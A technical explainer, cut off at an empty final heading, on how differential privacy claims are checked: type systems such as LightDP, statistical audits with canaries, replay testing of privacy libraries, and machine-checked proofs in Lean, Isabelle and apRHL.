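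As with the Laplace mechanism, each shift changes the probability density by a factor of at most e^(shift size / noise scale). Together, the two shifts change it by a factor of at most e^(1/4 + 2/8) = e^0.5. The same adjustment works for any number of "below" answers, and none of them adds to the privacy loss.

Small changes to the algorithm break this proof. In 2017, Lyu, Su and Li identified four published variants whose guarantee was weaker than claimed or absent. One mistake is to add noise to the threshold but not to the counts. Suppose two counts are 0 and 1 on D but 1 and 0 on D′. The output "below, above" occurs on D whenever the noisy threshold lies between 0 and 1. It is impossible on D′, where the threshold would have to be above 1 and no higher than 0, so the guarantee fails for every finite ε.

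Another variant publishes the noisy count that crossed the threshold instead of the word "above". Suppose the first 100 counts are all 0 on D and 1 on D′, the next count is the same on both, and the program publishes a negative number for it. The noisy threshold must then be negative. Each of the 100 "below" answers is e^(ε/4) times as likely on D as on D′, so all 100 together are e^(25ε) times as likely. The program can safely publish the count if it draws fresh noise for it and includes the extra privacy loss in the total.

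### Types that track distances between random draws

LightDP (Zhang and Kifer, 2017) turns the sparse vector proof into a type check. The type of each number includes the distance between its values in the two runs, and that distance can depend on what the program has computed. The threshold noise gets distance 1. The noise on a count gets distance 2 if the count is above the noisy threshold and 0 otherwise.

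The checker has to show that both runs take the same branch:

- If q plus its noise r is at least noisy_T, the other run's count is at least q − 1 and its noise is r + 2. The total is at least q + r + 1, which is at least noisy_T + 1.
- If q + r is below noisy_T, the other run's count is at most q + 1 and its noise is still r. The total is at most q + r + 1, which is below noisy_T + 1.

Fuzz assigns infinite sensitivity to a comparison on private data, but LightDP can allow the comparison here because it has the same result in both runs. The checker must also confirm that different draws in one run correspond to different draws in the other. Otherwise the proof could count the same probability twice.

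LightDP then replaces each random draw with an ordinary unknown number and adds a variable that tracks the privacy loss. Every draw increases this variable by its distance divided by the noise scale. The threshold adds ε/2, each "below" answer adds nothing, and the final "above" answer adds ε/2. A standard program verifier can show that the total never exceeds ε.

Zhang, Kifer and others followed this with ShadowDP in 2019. It handles algorithms such as Report Noisy Max, which adds noise of scale 2/ε to a list of scores and publishes only the position of the highest. The proof shifts the winner's noise by 2, for a privacy loss of ε, and leaves the other noise unchanged. But a program that reads the scores one by one can't identify the winner until the end, so ShadowDP has to undo the previous leader's shift whenever a new score takes the lead. It does this by tracking a "shadow" run with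 unshifted noise and switching the earlier draws to that run.

Someone still has to find distances that make the proof work, although CheckDP, from 2020, searches for them automatically. It also searches for counterexamples, meaning two neighbouring inputs and an output whose probabilities break the claimed bound. For a developer with a faulty variant of the sparse vector technique, a counterexample is much more useful than a type error, which might only mean that the checker is too limited to verify the program.

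### How hard it is to decide privacy exactly

No checker can avoid both false acceptances and false rejections for all programs. Suppose a program runs some other code and publishes a patient's record if that code finishes. The program is private exactly when the other code runs forever. A perfect privacy checker could therefore solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given code finishes, and no algorithm can do that. *Approximate Algorithms for Verifying Differential Privacy with Gaussian Distributions* (Bhusal, Chadha and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that privacy is undecidable even for programs whose only randomness is fair coin tosses.

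A program that only tosses coins and has no loops has finitely many possible runs, so an algorithm can in principle check them all, but this can take far too long. A program with 60 coin tosses has about 10¹⁸ possible sequences of results, and an exact checker has to determine how many of them lead to each output, for every pair of neighbouring inputs.

Bhusal and colleagues report the known complexity of deciding whether a claimed bound holds for programs with finitely many inputs, fair coins and a rational value of e^ε. For randomised Boolean circuits, which are loop-free programs that operate on bits, the problem is complete for the class coNP^#P. Roughly, #P covers counting coin sequences, and coNP covers showing that no violation exists. For programs with loops, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so a moderate amount of memory is enough but the running time may still be exponential. Type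 checkers are fast because they solve an easier problem, checking only whether their rules can prove the bound.

Gaussian noise adds another difficulty because its probabilities have no simple exact formula. According to Bhusal and colleagues, none of the earlier automatic tools they survey could verify programs that use it. Their method applies to loop-free programs with finitely many inputs and outputs. For two neighbouring inputs u and u′, the smallest δ that makes the guarantee true at a given ε is

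δ* = Σ max(Pr[M(u) = o] − e^ε · Pr[M(u′) = o], 0),

where the sum runs over all outputs o. This formula saves a great deal of work. With 25 counts, the sparse vector technique has 26 possible outputs but about 67 million sets of outputs, and the definition of privacy covers every set.

The algorithm calculates upper and lower limits for δ*. If the upper limit is no higher than the claimed δ, these two inputs satisfy the guarantee. If the lower limit is above δ, the program isn't private. Otherwise the algorithm increases its precision and tries again. It can run forever only if the claimed δ exactly equals δ* for some pair of inputs. Bhusal and colleagues therefore call the problem "almost decidable". A developer who gets no answer can claim a slightly larger δ.

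The tool DiPApprox verified a Gaussian version of the sparse vector technique at ε = 1.24 and δ = 0.01. With five counts, each either 0 or 1, it took 77 seconds to check all pairs of inputs. With 25 counts, it took over seven minutes to check a single pair and ran out of memory when checking all pairs. It rejected faulty variants with up to six counts in about two seconds or less. For Report Noisy Max with Gaussian noise, checking all pairs took about five minutes with four scores, but with five scores even a single pair exceeded the ten-minute limit.

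A δ of 0.01 is far too large for most uses. With its current settings, DiPApprox ignores Gaussian draws more than four standard deviations from the centre, which have a probability of about 0.006%, and counts that probability as possible error. It therefore couldn't confirm a δ of 10⁻⁶ with these settings, although the method allows wider limits. DiPApprox is well suited to finding mistakes in a short new algorithm, but far too limited to check a training run with thousands of steps and weights.

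### When a true bound is too weak

A checker will accept ε = 200 as readily as ε = 0.2 if the program declares it. Mironov gives a helpful way to judge the number. The output can multiply an attacker's odds that the dataset is D rather than D′ by at most e^ε. If the attacker starts out 50% sure that a patient is in the data, the most they can learn is:

| ε | Attacker's highest possible certainty |
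|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 10 | 99.995% |

These are upper limits, and a real attack may achieve much less. The limits also depend on the attacker's initial estimate. If they initially give the patient a 1 in 1,000 chance, an ε of 5 can raise it to about 13%.

Recent results for neural networks show how difficult it can be to get a useful bound. Ertan and van Dijk trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a dataset with 50,000 small training photographs, in shuffled batches of 128. They set the noise to 0.29 times the clipping limit, the minimum from their theorem on shuffled training. For one to 25 passes over the data, they compared accuracy with and without privacy, and used another group's accounting method to calculate the lowest ε that the private run could have:

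| Passes | Accuracy without privacy | Accuracy with clipping and noise | Lowest possible ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0% | 38.0% | 19.5 |
| 10 | 80.1% | 40.4% | 103.7 |
| 25 | 82.2% | 43.4% | 219.2 |

After 25 passes, the private model has lost almost half its accuracy and the guarantee is still meaningless. More noise would lower ε but probably reduce accuracy further at these settings.

The experiment doesn't show the best that private training can do, because Ertan and van Dijk chose the learning settings for training without noise and kept them for the private runs. With batches of 512 and slightly more noise, accuracy after 25 passes fell only from 79.5% to 61.9%. A text classifier with 136 million weights, trained on news articles in batches of 128, fell from 91.4% to 82.6%. The ε values are also calculated for an attacker who sees every noisy update, a worst-case assumption that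 Ertan and van Dijk suggest may be too strict. A weaker attacker might learn far less, but the checked bound doesn't show how much.

Even a small ε can be misleading when it applies to a single record and each person contributes many. With a pure guarantee of ε = 0.1 per message, which Mironov calls entry-level privacy, someone who wrote 200 messages has a guarantee of only ε = 20 for all of them together.

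The gap can grow faster with Gaussian noise. The earlier 100-step training run has ε ≈ 2.52 for adding or removing one record. A patient with 20 records can shift each noisy sum by 20 times as much, which multiplies ρ by 400, from 0.125 to 50. The same conversion formula gives ε ≈ 98 for that patient.

To protect patients instead of records, the program can add up each patient's gradients and clip the total to length C. The sensitivity per patient is then C, and the original noise gives ε ≈ 2.52 for everything a patient contributed. The programmer must also declare neighbouring datasets as differing by one patient, so that the checker verifies the per-patient guarantee. Clipping the total reduces accuracy somewhat, because a patient with 20 records now has no more influence on each update than a patient with one, while the noise stays the same.

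## Testing the running program

A type checker examines source code and relies on the noise sampler, random number generator and data loader without verifying them. An audit tests the running program that processes people's data, so it can expose faults in those components.

### Turning an attack into a bound on ε

The usual audit is an attempt to detect one record. The auditor picks a dataset D and an extra record that should be easy to detect, such as a photograph with the wrong label. This record is the canary, and D′ is D plus the canary. The audit has four steps:

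1. Train many models on D and many on D′, with fresh random draws each time.
2. Measure each model's loss on the canary, which tends to be lower if the model has trained on it.
3. Guess D′ if the loss is below a chosen threshold, and D otherwise.
4. Work out how often the guess is D′ for models trained on D′ (the true positive rate, TPR) and for models trained on D (the false positive rate, FPR).

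Guessing D′ is an outcome like any other, so the privacy definition requires TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ. Rearranging gives a lower bound on the program's real ε:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

If the TPR is 60% and the FPR is 30%, ε is at least about 0.69. The same argument for the guess D gives a second bound, ln((TNR − δ) / FNR), where TNR and FNR are the true and false negative rates. The auditor can use the larger bound, as *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) does in an audit of per-user privacy.

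These rates are only estimates, because the number of runs is finite. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an attack with one true positive and no false positives. The formula then gives an infinite ε, but two more runs could eliminate that evidence. Auditors therefore replace the measured TPR with a lower confidence limit and the measured FPR with an upper one. They usually use Clopper–Pearson limits, which are calculated from the exact probability of each possible count.

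### What 1,000 runs can show

Suppose the attack is perfect. It guesses correctly for all 1,000 models trained on D and all 1,000 trained on D′. If the true FPR were p, the probability of seeing no false positives would be (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% at p = 0.299%. This is the one-sided 95% limit on the FPR. By the same calculation, the TPR is at least 99.701%. Ignoring δ, the bound is

ε ≥ ln(0.99701 / 0.00299) ≈ 5.8.

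Each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the result holds with at least 90% confidence. No attack can do better with this method and this number of runs, even if the program publishes its training data.

An audit of this size therefore cannot refute a claim of ε = 8. Refuting it would take about 9,000 perfect runs on each side, and refuting a claim of ε = 10 would take about 66,000. If one training run takes a day on one machine, even 2,000 runs take five and a half machine-years.

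Claims of a smaller ε are much easier to refute. Even a mediocre attack, with 600 true positives and 300 false positives in 1,000 runs each, can refute a claim of ε = 0.5, because the confidence limits give ε ≥ 0.57.

The limit of 5.8 assumes nothing about the shape of the noise. An auditor who assumes that the attack's scores follow two normal curves can infer more, because the error rates then determine how far apart the curves are. The same perfect attack would put them at least 5.5 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to ε ≈ 38 at δ = 10⁻⁵. According to *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026), this Gaussian description fits DP-SGD well. But it assumes that training is implemented correctly, and it might not hold if the sampler is faulty.

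### Choosing the threshold too late

The confidence limits are valid only if the auditor fixes the threshold before looking at the results. Otherwise the auditor can try many thresholds and report the highest ε, which may be partly due to chance. Several published audits appear to have done this, according to Dorseuil and colleagues. Their recalculations with valid methods gave lower bounds between 5% and 93% smaller. Without a correction, the audits exceeded the true upper bound up to four times as often as their confidence level allowed. At 95% confidence, this would mean false alarms in up to 20% of audits of correct programs.

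One solution is to choose the threshold on a separate set of models. Another is to use stricter limits, so that they all hold at once. *Canaries in the Bank*, for example, spreads a total error rate of 5% over 20 limits, four for each of five canaries. With an equal split, each limit can be wrong only 0.25% of the time, and a perfect attack over 1,000 runs on each side shows a slightly lower ε, 5.1 instead of 5.8.

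### An audit that refuted ε = 0.21

In 2022, a new training method called Backpropagation Clipping trained a classifier of handwritten digits to 98.9% accuracy with what seemed to be unusually strong privacy (ε = 0.21 and δ = 10⁻⁵). Tramèr and colleagues noted that this result beat the state of the art by a factor of 30, and audited the published code.

They used the MNIST dataset of 60,000 digits as D. For the canary, they tried 25 images from the separate test set, each with a wrong label and a checkerboard pattern in one corner, and kept the one easiest to detect. They then trained 2,000 models to choose a threshold. They discarded all of these models before the audit to keep the statistics valid. For the audit, they trained 100,000 models on each dataset.

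The loss on the canary was below the threshold for 4,922 of the models trained with it and 174 of those trained without it. At ε = 0.21, the first number should be at most about 1.23 times the second, apart from δ, but it was 28 times as large. With very strict confidence limits, the TPR is at least 4.491% and the FPR at most 0.274%, so

ε ≥ ln((0.04491 − 0.00001) / 0.00274) ≈ 2.79.

If the true ε is lower than this bound, the probability of getting a bound this high by chance is below 10⁻¹⁰. The attack recognised the canary in only about 5% of the models trained on it, but it succeeded as an audit because false positives were so rare.

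The fault was in the sensitivity calculation. The method clips two quantities in each layer of the network, to lengths C₁ and C₂, so one record can change the layer's gradient by at most C₁ · C₂. The code divided this bound by the batch size, 4,096, because it averaged the loss over the batch. But it did the averaging before the clipping, so the clipped values could still have their full length. This made the noise 4,096 times too small. The method's developers accepted the finding and increased the noise, which significantly reduced the model's accuracy.

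Three of those developers, Stevens, Darais and Near, had also worked on Duet, the typed language for private training. Expertise in checking privacy evidently doesn't prevent this mistake in unchecked code. A type checker that derived the layer's sensitivity from the clipping steps should reject the divided bound, but it would accept the same error inside a trusted primitive.

The audit used eight graphics processors for 50 hours, but much of that time went into proving a larger violation than necessary. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that 1,000 models, or about eight hours on one processor, would have been enough to reject ε = 0.21 with 99% confidence. The estimate is this low only because each model trained in half a minute.

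### Audits that need one training run

*Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) avoids retraining by using many canaries at once. The auditor flips a fair coin for each of m canaries to decide whether to include it in the training data, trains one model, and scores every canary, for instance by its loss. The auditor then guesses that the best-scoring canaries were included and the worst-scoring ones were not, and makes no guess about the rest.

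If the program is ε-differentially private, each guess is correct with probability at most

e^ε / (e^ε + 1),

which is 73% at ε = 1. The canaries share one model, so the guesses aren't independent. Steinke and colleagues prove that the number of correct guesses is nevertheless no more likely to be high than if each guess were a separate coin toss with this probability. Guessing 90 of 100 canaries correctly therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that ε is at least about 1.6. A thousand correct guesses out of 1,000 would show 5.8, the same as the perfect attack above, but from one run instead of 2,000.

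With m canaries, a nonzero δ adds at most 2mδ to the probability of error. For 1,000 canaries and δ = 10⁻⁵, this is 0.02, so a 95% confidence level would fall to 93% at worst.

The proof depends on the coin flips. Adding 1,000 canaries together changes the dataset by 1,000 records, and the group privacy bound for a change that large would be useless. Because each canary's coin is independent, the analysis can consider one canary at a time and treat the others as part of the background.

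In practice, one-run audits find much less than the theoretical maximum. Steinke and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with a proved ε of 4, but their audit showed only that ε ≥ 1.8, even though they could see the weights after every step. The canaries reduced the model's accuracy by less than 5%. An audit with this large a gap can miss bugs. If a fault raised the program's real ε from 4 to 8 and the audit found the same fraction of it, the result would be about 3.6, which is below the proved 4, so the program would pass.

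### How tight audits are in 2025 and 2026

An audit is tight if its lower bound is close to the proved upper bound. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, report that existing audits of DP-SGD come within about 30% of the proved bound under a broad range of assumptions about what the attacker can see. For a proved ε of 8, this would be a lower bound of around 6. Some audits get this close by letting the auditor choose a canary's gradient directly or start training from specially chosen weights. Some of the reported lower bounds may also be too high, since Dorseuil and colleagues list audits of this kind among those that seem to have picked their thresholds too late.

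Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2025), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing*, judge audits by whether they need few runs, leave the program unmodified and give tight bounds. They conclude that audits can be both efficient and tight for simple mechanisms, but that achieving both for DP-SGD is still far off. A developer can currently get a tight result by using a great deal of computation or by giving the auditor unrealistic powers, but not by adding a few canaries to an ordinary training run.

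One-run audits are weakest when the auditor sees only the finished model or its answers. *UniAud* (2025) describes these black-box audits as significantly looser than white-box ones, which use the intermediate weights. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) cites experiments by Steinke and colleagues suggesting that, for some algorithms, the gap would remain however many canaries the auditor used. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) works out when a one-run audit is feasible by treating each canary's coin flip as a bit sent through a noisy channel.

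White-box audits can still be improved. Steinke's method turns each canary's score into a yes-or-no guess, so a score far above the cutoff counts no more than one just above it. *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adds up the scores themselves. In DP-SGD the total is approximately normal, and its distribution gives a tighter bound from the same run. The strongest attacks are harder to use because they often train many extra models for comparison. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) excludes them because this extra training would defeat the purpose of a one-run audit.

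A low result is also hard to interpret. Modi and colleagues added a filter to DP-SGD that removes suspicious-looking records during training. They proved the same bound on ε with the filter as without it, but the audited ε dropped to almost zero on a wide set of published tests that plant a canary image in the training data. They acknowledge that the filtered program may be more private than its proof can show, or that the filter may only be removing the kind of record that current audits use.

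### Replaying a run on a neighbouring dataset

An audit of the whole program needs many samples, and a failure doesn't reveal which line is wrong. Re:cord-play, the tool that Cebere and colleagues released in February 2026, inspects the program's internals instead. The developer marks each noise function in the code and states which argument holds the private value and which holds the sensitivity. They also mark values that should be public, such as the number of training steps.

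One of the tool's examples is a program that counts records, doubles the count and adds Laplace noise. The doubled count has sensitivity 2, but the programmer has written 1. The test works as follows:

1. **Record.** The program runs on a dataset with three records. The noise function receives 6 and returns, say, 6.8. The tool saves both numbers, the function's settings and the state of the random number generator.
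2. **Replay.** The program runs again on a dataset with four records. This time the noise function receives 8, but the tool makes it return the saved 6.8. It also restores the saved state of the random number generator, so that any later random choices are the same.
3. **Compare public values.** Everything that should be public, including the order of the calls to noise functions, must be identical in the two runs.
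4. **Compare private values.** The inputs to the noise function were 6 and 8. They differ by 2, more than the declared sensitivity of 1, so the test fails and points to this call.

Reusing the saved noisy outputs matters most in a training run, because it gives both runs the same weights at every step. Any difference between their gradients then comes from the extra record alone. With fresh noise, the weights would differ after the first step, and the effect of the extra record could no longer be separated from that of the noise. Typing rules that treat a noisy result as public likewise give it the same value in both runs for the rest of the program.

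This test assumes that the noise function works correctly. An extension, Re:cord-play-sample, drops this assumption. It takes the two saved inputs, here 6 and 8, and runs the noise function on each many times, for example 100,000. It then trains a simple classifier to tell the two sets of outputs apart, and estimates the function's privacy loss from the classifier's error rates. It combines the estimates for all the noise functions into a total for the program.

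Testing each function separately takes far less computation than retraining a model, because the program doesn't have to prepare the data or compute a gradient again for each sample. But the total is only an estimate, because a better classifier might separate the outputs more reliably.

Re:cord-play measures a distance between two runs, whereas DDuo, the Python library that tracks sensitivities during a run, derives a bound from rules. Re:cord-play therefore works with library functions that have no sensitivity rule, but it checks only the pairs of datasets that someone tries.

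### What the replays found

Cebere and colleagues report 13 violations across the 12 libraries, but their results table marks only 12, in eight of the libraries. Four are wrong sensitivities, including the SmartNoise SQL error, which doesn't harm privacy. Two are errors in the amount of noise. In the other six, private data affected supposedly public values or decisions. These six leaks bypass the noise functions, so a developer who checked only the noise formulas would miss them.

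Earlier examples from this audit concerned wrong constants and missing clamps. These three are leaks of the other kind:

- **Diffprivlib's logistic regression** finds the possible labels by looking at the training data. If only one patient has a rare disease, removing that patient removes a label, and the trained model has one class fewer. No amount of noise in the weights hides this.
- **The synthetic data library dpmm** takes the range of each column from its largest value. If the oldest patient is 104 and the next oldest is 99, removing the oldest patient changes the range of ages that the program considers possible.
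- **Synthcity** uses a private method to choose between candidate links in a statistical model. It then looks up the exact score of the chosen link and keeps or drops the link depending on that score, which is private.

In each case, the replay with one record added or removed can produce a different public value or sequence of steps, at which point the test stops. A type checker that bans branching on private data should reject all three, provided the data has a private type from the start.

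Cebere and colleagues also fed the libraries infinite values and NaN ("not a number"), which results from operations such as 0/0. Every comparison with NaN is false, so a clamp that checks whether a value is below the minimum or above the maximum leaves NaN unchanged. One NaN makes the whole sum NaN, even after noise is added, so the output reveals that such a record was present. Seven of the ten implementations tested mishandled these values. A type checker whose rules assume real numbers would not detect the problem.

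The tool needs control over the random number generator, so it can't test programs that take randomness from special hardware. It also doesn't yet work with systems that spread a computation over many machines. Developers must mark the values that should be public, and they may forget some.

### Comparing tests with types

| | Type checker | Statistical audit | Replay test |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it examines | Source code | The running program | Values inside two runs |
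| Datasets covered | All | Usually one pair | One pair per test |
| Noise sampler | Trusted | Tested | Trusted, unless sampled separately |
| Meaning of a failure | The rules could not prove the bound | The claim is almost certainly false | Private data moved a value further than declared, or reached public code |
| Meaning of a pass | The bound holds if the assumptions do | This attack found no violation | This pair exposed no error |
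| Typical cost | Under a second | One to many thousands of training runs | Two short runs |

Annamalai and colleagues prefer audits to type checkers. They argue that type systems rely on the basic noise functions being correct, require special languages and are hard to apply to algorithms as complex as DP-SGD. The first point is right and is the best reason to test. The other two are too strong, since Forte checks ordinary Rust code, and in 2019 Duet checked versions of noisy gradient descent with clipping and random batches.

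They also write that if an audit fails to refute a claim, users can be assured at some level of confidence that the program satisfies it. This doesn't follow, because the confidence level describes how precisely the audit measured one attack's error rates on one pair of datasets. A stronger attack or a different canary might do much better. Tramèr and colleagues noted that a failure with their chosen image would not have confirmed the claim. Searching for better inputs helps, and CheckDP can do this automatically for short algorithms, but no finite set of tests covers every dataset.

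A dishonest developer can defeat black-box tests. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (Bell, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a training service could contain a hidden trigger, based on a digital signature, that switches off its privacy protection. Without the secret key, an auditor who submits datasets and studies the resulting models has no practical way to find the trigger. A type checker should reject such a program because it branches on private data, but this helps only if the auditor can see the source code and knows that the service runs it.

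Cryptographic proofs can close that gap by showing outsiders that the developer followed a private algorithm, without revealing the data or the model. For a simple classifier on a dataset the size of MNIST, Bell and colleagues reduced the checking time from about 100 hours to three, on a laptop. Their method requires a convex loss, so it doesn't cover neural networks.

### Tests for code that already type-checks

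Once code passes the type checker, retesting its sums and constants is mostly wasted effort. The useful tests check the assumptions that type checking relies on but does not verify.

A tester can check the noise sampler on its own. Suppose Laplace noise should give ε = 1 for a count. The tester draws a million noisy results for a true count of 0 and a million for a true count of 1, then compares how often the result is at least 1. With correct noise, the rates are about 18.4% and 50%, which give a statistical lower bound on ε of about 0.995. If the noise scale is 10% too small, the first rate falls to 16.5% and the bound rises to about 1.10, which refutes the claim that ε = 1. With only 1,000 draws for each count, the bound for the faulty sampler would typically be about 0.94, so the test would miss the fault.

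This comparison would not reveal the gaps in floating-point noise that Mironov exploited, so the developer also has to check how the sampler rounds. The developer can quickly test for a fixed seed by starting the program twice and comparing the noise.

The tests should run the program on unusual data and include the code that loads and prepares the records, because the type checker may not have checked that code. Useful neighbouring datasets include an empty one, one with a rare label, and ones with NaN, infinite values or numbers near the limits of their format.

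Tramèr and colleagues suggest checking the length of the gradients, which would have caught the fault in Backpropagation Clipping. If one record can change a batch's gradient by at most s, as claimed, the gradient of a batch of B records can't be longer than B · s before noise is added. This test is worthwhile even when the rest of the code has types, because the clipping function is often a trusted primitive.

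A tester can check for Poisson sampling by looking at the batch sizes. With 10,000 records and a sampling probability of 1%, Poisson sampling gives batches of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of about 10. If every batch has exactly 100 records, the loader is not using Poisson sampling, and the privacy accounting may be wrong.

An auditor can first train a small model thousands of times, since each run takes seconds, using the same sampler, loader and optimiser as the large model. A one-run audit with canaries can then test the full-size program. The auditor should set the threshold and the number of guesses in advance, because choosing either one to get the best result introduces the same bias.

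It also makes sense for the developer to test the audit by deliberately halving the noise or removing the clipping, then checking whether the audit detects the change. Wang and colleagues' audits of DP-SGD detected a subtle leak on small datasets, but an audit that misses halved noise in a large model is unlikely to find anything subtler.

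## Proof assistants and the verification of trained models

A proof assistant can establish that a noise sampler is correct by checking each step of a mathematical proof that covers all inputs and all random draws, whereas tests can only expose faults. Researchers have used proof assistants to verify noise functions and composition rules that type checkers accept without proof, and have started to verify private training itself.

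In machine learning, "formal verification" often means a proof about one trained network, for example that small changes to a photograph cannot change the label the network gives it. Such a proof doesn't involve the training algorithm.

### Verified noise in SampCert

de Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues (2024), in *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy*, describe SampCert, a library for the proof assistant Lean with over 12,000 lines of proof. Its starting point is a short list of properties that any useful measure of privacy loss should have. The losses of successive computations add up, even if the second depends on the result of the first. Post-processing costs nothing, a constant output has a loss of zero, and every bound converts to an (ε, δ) guarantee. SampCert proves that both ε-differential privacy and zCDP, the measure used earlier for Gaussian noise, have these properties.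 A programmer can then prove once that a histogram is private and get both guarantees.

SampCert also contains verified samplers for discrete Laplace and discrete Gaussian noise, which use only whole numbers and fractions. To draw Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the program first draws a whole number y from a discrete Laplace distribution with scale t, where t is a whole number close to σ. It keeps y with probability

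e^(−(|y| − σ²/t)²/(2σ²))

and otherwise starts again. The probability of drawing y is proportional to e^(−|y|/t), so the probability of drawing and keeping it is proportional to

e^(−|y|/t) · e^(−(|y| − σ²/t)²/(2σ²)) = e^(−y²/(2σ²)) · e^(−σ²/(2t²)).

The last factor is the same for every y, so the values the program keeps follow the discrete Gaussian distribution exactly. The proof that this noise preserves privacy is harder and uses the Poisson summation formula, a result from Fourier analysis that was already in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics.

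All randomness in SampCert comes from random bytes supplied by the operating system. Converting bytes into other random numbers is easy to get wrong. For example, a byte has 256 possible values, so a program that uses a byte's last decimal digit as a random digit will pick each of 0 to 5 with probability 26/256, but each of 6 to 9 with probability 25/256. SampCert does this conversion in verified Lean code. Running the samplers directly from Lean requires trusting only 57 additional lines of C++, along with Lean's compiler and the operating system.

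Amazon Web Services uses the samplers in its privacy products, but the team first translated them into Python by way of another language, Dafny. Amazon therefore has to trust the translation rather than those 57 lines. It has not deployed SampCert's verified queries because they would be harder to fit into its existing database code. In a comparison of Python versions, SampCert's Gaussian sampler took less than half as long as the published implementation of the same algorithm.

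The proofs don't cover running time, so they don't rule out the timing attacks on discrete noise described earlier. de Medeiros and colleagues plan to address this in future work. SampCert also cannot easily handle floating-point samplers, which most training software uses. A developer could use SampCert's discrete noise for training by first rounding each clipped gradient to a fixed grid. With 125,000 weights, a clipping limit of 1 and a grid spacing of one millionth, rounding lengthens a gradient by at most √125,000 / 2,000,000, or about 0.0002, so the sensitivity hardly changes.

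A proof assistant could also supply proofs in some of the places where OpenDP lacks written arguments. Sato cites a 2026 project by Amy Feng that formalises functions from the OpenDP library in Lean. Forte's primitives also have machine-checked lemmas.

### An Isabelle proof for private training

Sato's draft library for the proof assistant Isabelle covers continuous noise and a form of stochastic gradient descent. It has 18,043 lines, including comments, but only 2,739 concern the Gaussian mechanism and training. Most of the others develop the theory of Rényi divergence, which other proofs could reuse.

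The training theorem assumes that neighbouring datasets have the same size and differ in one record. In each of T rounds, the program includes each record with probability b. It clips the record's gradient to length C and adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Replacing a record can move its clipped gradient by 2C, so if the program used that record in every round, the Rényi loss of order α would be 2αC²/σ² per round. Sato proves that with sampling, the loss for the whole run is at most

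T · ln(1 − b + b · e^((α − 1) · 2αC²/σ²)) / (α − 1).

In the earlier example, with 100 rounds, C = 1, σ = 20 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this gives ε ≈ 5.30 when b = 1, as before. With b = 0.01, the best α is about 19, and ε falls to about 0.89.

Sato calls this bound rough. For small losses, it is proportional to b, so sampling 1% of the records reduces the Rényi loss by a factor of about 100. The bound in the standard analysis of DP-SGD is proportional to b², so the same sampling would reduce the loss by a factor of about 10,000.

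The verified program also differs from standard DP-SGD in that it adds noise to every sampled record's gradient, whereas DP-SGD adds noise once to the sum. With a batch of 100 records and the same σ, the total noise in Sato's program is ten times as large. The argument behind the rough bound should also work for noise on the sum, since that sum changes by at most 2C, but someone would have to write the proof.

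This difference probably explains a surprising claim in the draft. Sato reports a gap in a central lemma of Abadi and colleagues' 2016 paper on DP-SGD and gives a counterexample with a single record. If the program doesn't select the record, it adds no noise and outputs exactly zero, which reveals that the batch was empty. But the 2016 lemma concerns a program that adds noise to the sum even when the batch is empty, so the counterexample doesn't seem to apply.

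Like the type systems, Sato's proof assumes exact real numbers and a perfect noise sampler, and it produces no runnable program. SampCert has a verified sampler but no theorem about training. Connecting the two would require a proof about rounding, or a version of the training theorem for discrete noise.

### Logics that compare two runs

A relational program logic is less restrictive than a type system and more specialised than a general proof assistant. It has rules for proving statements about two runs of a program. The best-known one for privacy is apRHL, which Barthe, Köpf and others introduced in 2012 as part of CertiPriv. A statement in apRHL has the form

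{P} c₁ ~ c₂ {Q}, with privacy loss (ε, δ).

P relates the variables of the two runs before they start, and Q relates them afterwards. To prove that a program is private, one chooses "the datasets are neighbours" for P and "the outputs are equal" for Q. The two runs can still produce different outputs, but the proof pairs their random draws, as in the proof of the sparse vector technique, and ε and δ measure how much the probabilities of the paired draws can differ.

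Consider a hospital program that branches on private data:

```
if total_age > 250000:
    x = count + 1
else:
    x = count
release x + laplace(b)
```

Fuzz gives this program infinite sensitivity because of the comparison. In apRHL, a person can separately consider the cases where the two runs take the same branch and where they take different ones. If a new patient raises the count by 1 and also pushes the total age over the threshold, x rises by 2; otherwise it rises by 1. So x changes by at most 2, and the program's privacy loss is 2/b.

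Later versions of apRHL have a more flexible rule for noise. Suppose the two runs add Laplace noise of scale b to values m₁ and m₂. For any number k, the user may assume that the second result exceeds the first by k, at a privacy loss of |m₁ + k − m₂|/b. Choosing k = 0 gives the ordinary Laplace mechanism. Other choices give the shifts used in the privacy proof of the sparse vector technique. LightDP tracks these shifts in its types, but apRHL is more general because Q can be any relation that the user can state and prove.

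As with the stability proofs in EasyCrypt, the user has to do much of the work by hand, which can include difficult mathematics. For example, CertiPriv has a rule for a discrete form of Gaussian noise, but the user must first prove a bound on the distribution's tails. According to de Medeiros and colleagues, CertiPriv's developers never completed an example with this rule.

Fuzzi, which Zhang, Roth and colleagues published in 2019, reduces this effort by combining a logic with a type checker. An expert proves in apRHL that a building block, such as a loop with advanced composition, has a certain privacy loss. The proof justifies a new typing rule, which lets other programmers use the building block without seeing the proof. The team wrote four private machine learning algorithms in Fuzzi, and the checker derived tight sensitivity bounds for them. This division of labour seems sensible because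 the difficult proofs usually concern a few components that many programs share.

More recent work uses separation logic, which was originally designed for programs that change data in memory. It treats memory as a resource that different parts of a program can own. Haselwarter and colleagues treat the privacy budget as such a resource. A function with a budget of ε = 1 can use 0.3 and pass on the remaining 0.7, but it cannot copy the budget. This allows proofs about code that reuses stored answers without further privacy loss, or refuses a query when the budget runs out. Private data services need these features, but a type system like Fuzz's can't describe them. These proofs, too, are mostly written by hand.

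### What AI-written proofs cost

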